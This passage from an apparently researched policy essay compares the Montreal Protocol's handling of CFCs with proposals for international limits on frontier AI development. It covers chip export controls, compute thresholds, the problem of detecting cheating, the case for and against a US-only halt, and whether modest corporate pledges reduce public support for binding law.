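The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and, after 1990, helped developing countries pay for substitutes. By November 2023, governments had contributed $5 billion to the protocol's fund, according to the Stimson Center. Governments may be able to apply stronger pressure over AI, because developers need huge numbers of advanced chips and few companies can make them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that researchers consider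 computing power easier to detect, measure and withhold than other things developers need. Under "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals Hatz reviews, countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that do not take part.

But a penalty for staying out works only if joining ends it. A country outside the Protocol could escape the trade restrictions by meeting the limits anyway. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If the chip controls stay in place whatever China does, they may slow China down but give it no reason to join. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' study of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could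 see a proposal to freeze AI while the United States is ahead in much the same way.

Some proposals rely more on force. A draft treaty by MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, would allow sanctions and, if other methods failed, narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing it (MIRI's *Summary* 2026). Governments had nothing comparable for CFCs and did not need it, because a few years of cheating by a small country would not have destroyed the ozone layer.

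Cheating on an AI limit would also be harder to detect. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11 were rising although governments had banned it, and investigators traced them to illegal production in China. A secret training run releases no comparable gas that would reveal it, so inspectors would have to find the chips and data centres. The limit would also need frequent revision, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computing power. Scholefield and colleagues cite one recommendation to revise such thresholds every couple of months.

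As under the Protocol, the form of the limit would determine whether early restraint counted against a country. A treaty that cut each country's computing power by a percentage of its current level would penalise those that had already held back, and would encourage others to build quickly before the base year. A fixed threshold would avoid this. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put the threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations per training run, a 10,000-fold range.

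Most current AI diplomacy does not set limits. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools would be for use if a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. These plans resemble the Vienna Convention, which committed governments to prepare for controls without adopting any.

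### A lead that can grow

The largest difference between CFCs and AI is what a rival gains by continuing when others stop. When the United States gave up CFC sprays, European chemical companies kept their customers and ended up with a larger share of the market. That mattered to DuPont, but it did not threaten American security. Selling more CFCs in one year also did not make a company better at inventing them in the next.

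A lead in AI could be worth far more than a lead in aerosols. A country with much better AI might gain an advantage in cyberattacks, weapons and scientific research. The lead might also grow, because a better model can help build the next one. One of Amodei's reasons for considering a pause undesirable, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", would not have been a plausible objection to the aerosol ban.

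This objection is weaker if the leading country could not control what it built. Winning the race would then bring no lasting advantage, and a rival's progress would be as dangerous to the rival as to anyone else. Much of the disagreement about restraining AI first therefore depends on whether developers can learn to control very capable AI in the time available. Amodei believes they can build it safely and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, though that promise depends on the company's own judgement. Lifland doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe, and thinks the world probably needs many years of slower progress, which would require an international agreement.

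### An American halt

The best argument for a US-only halt is that American companies are ahead. They are the most likely to build the first dangerous system, so stopping them would delay it, and they could stay ahead if the halt were shorter than their lead. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

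A halt would also answer the accusation that the United States wanted others to stop while it continued. The ozone talks went better once the Americans offered cuts of their own.

One argument against restraining AI first is that a country could lose its lead before its rivals agree to limits. Almost nine years passed between when the aerosol ban took effect and when the Protocol was signed. If China took even a tenth as long to agree to limits on AI, an American lead of seven months would be gone by then. The ban is also poor evidence that setting an example persuades rivals, since the EC and Japan still refused limits on CFCs six years after it took effect.

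China might not believe in the halt, either. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 debate essay, argued that an announcement by one company or country would not be credible without assurances and would probably not end the race. Many supporters of a pause accept much of this. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter keeps explaining that the aim is a mutual pause with China, while the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one.

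Once the United States had banned CFC aerosols, it could no longer offer that step in exchange for European cuts. If it halted AI development, it could still offer China an extension of the halt, because American companies could start again. But that offer would lose value as China caught up, so the United States would have to set a date for resuming development if there was no agreement. Without that deadline, China might do best to keep negotiating while it continued to develop AI.

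A treaty would not remove this problem entirely, because countries outside it could also catch up. Finke recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct.

### Whether small commitments weaken demand for larger ones

If people think a modest rule has solved a problem, they may stop asking for a stronger one. This effect could be weaker for AI than it was for CFCs. The switch to other propellants took CFCs out of spray cans, where most people came across them. A 14-day wait inside Anthropic changes nothing the public sees, so anyone who worried about chatbots or jobs before the pledge has the same reasons to worry afterwards.

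Anthropic's steps do not seem to have satisfied its critics so far. Häggström and Lifland both asked for more, and Amodei's own requests grew between September and November. But these people follow AI closely, as the EPA officials who kept working on CFCs after the ban followed ozone. Legislators and voters who know only that companies have promised to slow down might react differently. They could easily overestimate the promise, as Americans may have overestimated the spray ban, because "Anthropic will slow down" sounds like more than a two-week delay.

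Researchers could test this with a survey experiment that tells a random half of the respondents about the White House accord or Anthropic's waiting period, then asks everyone whether they support a binding law. Clearly lower support among those told about the commitments would be good evidence of a calming effect. A third group could also learn how long the wait was and how little delay Lifland expects from it. If support recovered in that group, the problem would be how companies describe their pledges more than the pledges themselves.

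An experiment of this kind measures opinion on one day, but what happens over several years matters more. Monthly counts of news stories and regular polls, starting well before September 2026, would show whether concern fell after the accord or had been falling already. Nobody seems to have assembled such a record for CFCs, which is one reason the dispute about the aerosol ban is so hard to settle. Legislators' votes and speeches would be more direct evidence. If members of Congress who had supported a binding law began to cite the accord as a reason to wait, small commitments would be doing the harm that critics attribute to the aerosol ban. The accord would be helping if those members cited the outside auditors' findings as a reason to act.
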